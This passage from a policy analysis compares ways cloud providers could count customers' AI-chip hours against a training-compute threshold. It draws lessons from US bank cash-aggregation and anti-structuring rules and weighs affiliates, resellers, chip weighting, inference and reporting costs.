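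The 365-day total passes its limit on 25 December. If all four rentals were for one model, that model has just reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and the provider finds out five days before training ends. If they were for four different models, the largest has taken only 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The customer could also get around the longer window by postponing the last rental until the following April, when the hours from March would no longer count. The 365-day total would then peak at 58.1 million in September and stand at 48.5 million when the last rental ended, though the model would still have used just over 10²⁶ FLOP. Few developers would want to leave a model unfinished for four extra months, but a fixed calendar year would be easier to exploit, since the customer would only have to split its work between December and January.

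Combining the running total with the reservation check gives the provider a much earlier warning. When the customer orders the December cluster, the customer's total is 58.1 million and the order adds 14.4 million, so the provider can see before 1 December that the customer will pass the limit. Egan and Heim's list of possible duties includes something similar, which is watching for contract changes that take a customer over the threshold. Adding each extension to the running total also covers a customer who books two weeks at a time and keeps extending.

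### The five designs on five jobs

The next table applies the designs to five of the jobs compared earlier. The rolling totals are for one provider, and the reservation check assumes the customer books the whole rental in one order.

| Job | Owner's register | Peak report | 30-day total | 365-day total | Reservation check | Developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202,000 H100s for one day | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
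| 50,500 H100s for 58 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 757 H100s for a year | Depends on the pool | No | No | No | No | No |
| One model on 30,000 H100s from each of four providers in turn | Depends on the pools | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ten customers sharing 120,000 H100s, three days each | Yes, once | Yes, ten times | No | No | No | No |

Only two of these jobs train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. One stays with a single provider, and every design detects it, though the 365-day total does so only on the last day. The other moves between four providers, and none of the counts by customer detects it because each provider supplies only 21.6 million H100-hours. The developer's report reveals it if the developer is honest. If the providers combined their records, the 365-day total would also detect it, on day 98 of 120.

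Peak reports produce 11 warnings about customers who are far below the training threshold. The warnings would help a government that wants to know who could suddenly run a very large number of models, but they are a poor guide to who is training one.

The results depend on the limit. If the 365-day limit were 7 million H100-hours, to match the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ten customers who share a pool and each stage of the run on four providers would also exceed it. The one-day customer, with 4.8 million H100-hours, and the year-long customer, with 6.6 million, would still be under it.

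### How banks add up cash

US banks already add up transactions over time. A bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, the current text of the regulation, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. The bank must count transactions at all its domestic branches together. It has 15 days to file the report and must keep a copy for five years, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a Bank Secrecy Act guide for bank examiners.

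Someone could deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday without passing the daily limit. US law therefore also bans "structuring", which means arranging transactions to avoid a report, even across several days or banks. A bank that suspects structuring must file a separate report.

A compute rule could likewise combine a simple total with a ban on dividing work to stay below it. The developer that used four providers in turn would break such a ban if it switched to avoid being noticed, but not if it switched because each provider had chips free for only 30 days. Its reason could be difficult to prove.

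One business day is far too short to cover a training run, but the same regulations have a longer window for businesses that receive cash. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a business to add up payments over 12 months if they belong to one transaction or to related ones, and to report within 15 days of the payment that takes the total over $10,000. This rule is closer to what is needed when one model is trained on several rented clusters, but a business normally knows what a payment is for, while a cloud provider may not know whether two rentals were for the same model.

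The comparison with banking fails in other ways too. Cash amounts can simply be added up, but chip-hours need weighting because a B200 can do more computation in an hour than an A100, and either chip may have been idle. A late report about cash can still help investigators trace the money, but when a report arrives 15 days after a customer releases its cluster, the developer may already have a finished model that it can copy.

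Cash and compute limits also become outdated in different ways. The $10,000 cash limit dates from 1970, and Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that members of Congress want the Treasury to raise it. Inflation brings more ordinary transactions over a fixed cash limit every year. Faster chips bring more customers over a compute limit, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models below it. Egan and Heim therefore want government and industry to review the compute limit regularly. They accept that it might need to go down as well as up.

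They also draw a lesson from the early years of the banking rule. Regulators did not enforce it until 1985, and until then few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers.

### Affiliates, resellers and several providers

Suppose three affiliates of one company each rent 12,000 H100s for 90 days. Each rents 25.9 million H100-hours, and together they rent 77.8 million, which is over the limit. Whether the rule applies to them depends on its conditions for treating separate companies as one.

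Banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. According to the FFIEC, a bank should combine them if it finds that they do not operate separately, for example because they share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays another's expenses. The remote-access rule instead depends on a company's ultimate parent.

For compute, the parent company seems a better starting point, because setting up a new affiliate is cheap compared with renting 12,000 chips. A provider could then count an affiliate separately if it shows that it operates independently. Sharing stored checkpoints with other affiliates would be good evidence that it does not. This approach reverses the banks' presumption, and neither the banking guidance nor the remote-access rule contains a procedure for it.

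A rule that added up usage by beneficial owner would cause double counting. The US definition that Egan and Heim cite includes anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, so one company's chip-hours could count towards four owners. Adding up usage by ultimate parent would avoid this, because a company has at most one.

Resellers also need a rule. A bank has to record both people's identities when someone brings in cash on another person's behalf. Egan and Heim similarly suggest that providers investigate who is subletting their compute, where relevant. If existing contracts don't entitle a provider to this information, it could count all of a reseller's chip-hours as one customer's until the reseller identifies who used them. This default goes beyond the published schemes, but it would give resellers a reason to identify their customers.

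When a customer uses several unrelated providers, somebody has to combine the providers' records. The providers might do it themselves, if competition law allows. Egan and Heim point out that US competition authorities have already said companies can share information about cybersecurity threats in a properly designed scheme, and recommend similar guidance for compute.

Alternatively, providers could report to a government office that adds up each customer's use. Each provider would have to report customers well below the full limit. If a customer divides 70 million H100-hours among four providers, one of them must supply at least 17.5 million. A reporting level of 17.5 million would therefore guarantee that the office heard from at least one provider, and it could then ask the others. The lower level would also cover more customers who are not training a large model, and a customer with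 ten providers could still stay below it. Neither Egan and Heim nor *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes such a reporting level.

### Which chip-hours should count?

Providers need to use the same weight for each type of chip, or two of them could reach different totals for identical rentals. The safest source for these weights would be an official list of exact figures. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate that the remote-access threshold is about 750 H100s. That estimate is accurate enough for a news article, but 750 H100s have only 11.9 million TPP, which is below the 12 million threshold.

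The list would also have to specify the arithmetic precision used to compare chips. If a new chip is much faster than an H100 only in 4-bit arithmetic, a developer that trains in 16-bit gains nothing from the extra speed. A weight based on the chip's 4-bit speed would overstate that developer's total, while a weight based on its 16-bit speed would understate the total of a developer that can train in 4-bit. The regulator could choose the precision that most large developers use and update the list when they switch to another.

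A rolling total based on billing includes chips that a customer reserved but left idle. Excluding them would make the total more accurate, but the provider would need readings from the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* says customers can alter some of these readings by changing how their programs run, though this usually slows the programs down. A sensible rule would count every assigned hour at first, then let a customer near the limit show that some chips were idle.

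The assumed utilisation affects the count more than the occasional idle chip does. If the provider counted every hour at the chip's peak rate, a customer would reach 10²⁶ operations at 28 million H100-hours, instead of 70 million at 40% utilisation. The count would then be a true upper bound, but the rule would cover many more customers. The 40% assumption is a compromise, and a developer with higher utilisation could train a model above the threshold without reaching the chip-hour limit.

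Exempting inference would exclude many customers who are not training anything from the rule. For example, a company that ran a chatbot on 8,000 H100s for a year would use 70 million H100-hours. However, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that using more compute to run a model can also make it more capable, so an exemption might miss important gains in capability.

One proposal is for cloud providers to track large amounts of inference and report any that exceeds the compute used to train the model by a set margin, unless the user is authorised or trusted. Billing records would not be enough for this, because the provider would have to know which model the customer was running and how much compute went into training it. If the margin were the same for every model, a weak model trained with little compute would, oddly, trigger a report sooner than a strong one. The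 proposal acknowledges that such monitoring would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs.

A weather service might rent AI chips in large numbers every month for scientific work, which could trigger repeated checks. Banks do not have to report cash transactions by certain "exempt persons", who can include businesses that meet set criteria. A compute rule could similarly exempt known research bodies from these checks, while the provider kept counting their chip-hours in case they started training a large model.

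### When to report, and what it costs

The reporting date should depend on the purpose. If a government only wants statistics, a monthly report is enough. The remote-access rule already requires monthly reports on some chip shipments to five countries, and the National Law Review says these reports are due on the first business day of the following month. On that schedule, a customer that rented 202,000 H100s on 2 March would appear in a report at the start of April, four weeks after returning them.

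Only a check before the rental could prevent misuse, but it would be awkward for clusters that start within minutes. The provider could instead check customers when they ask for a higher quota. An approved customer could then start and release clusters freely up to that level, and the provider would repeat the check only if the customer wanted more or changed owners. This adapts how quotas already work, and none of the five designs requires it.

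Reports also reveal commercial secrets. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers keep the records themselves and contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It warns that foreign customers may still be wary, because governments can force companies to hand over data. For example, in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts.

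The banking rules show how expensive reporting can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime. Orrick (2026) summarises a letter in which members of Congress put the annual cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion. In the letter itself, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complains about an emphasis on "low-value reporting" and outdated thresholds.

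A compute rule with a high limit should cost far less than a rule for reporting $10,000 in cash. Many ordinary businesses handle that much cash, but 70 million H100-hours cost $126 million even at $1.80 an hour. Egan and Heim expect the rule to affect only a few customers of a few large providers. Costs would rise quickly if it covered everyone. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that critics called the US proposal to verify the identity of all foreign cloud customers ineffective against cyberattacks, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers.

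### The case for no provider duty

A government could also leave providers out and place every duty on developers. Developers know which operations belong to which model, and the European and American training laws already apply to them. BSA, a software trade association, proposed a partial version of this approach, in which foreign customers would report their own training. US export policy also long treated cloud services as out of scope, though for legal reasons.

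A duty on cloud providers would also miss some of the most important cases. *Governing Through the Cloud* accepts that a developer and a provider with close ties have unusually strong incentives to agree on false reports. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models that need little compute already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They also warn that customers who value privacy could move to countries with fewer rules.

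These arguments are persuasive against requiring routine reports on large numbers of customers, but less so against imposing any duty at all, because a developer's figure is hard to challenge if nobody else has kept a record. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing, and a developer just below a threshold has a reason to choose a low estimate.

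A much smaller duty would meet most of the objections. Providers could keep records of each large customer's chip-hours, chip types and network settings for five years, as banks keep their cash reports, and hand them over only under a court order. They already collect most of this for billing and maintenance. The government would get no warning before a model was finished, but it could later check whether a developer had told the truth.
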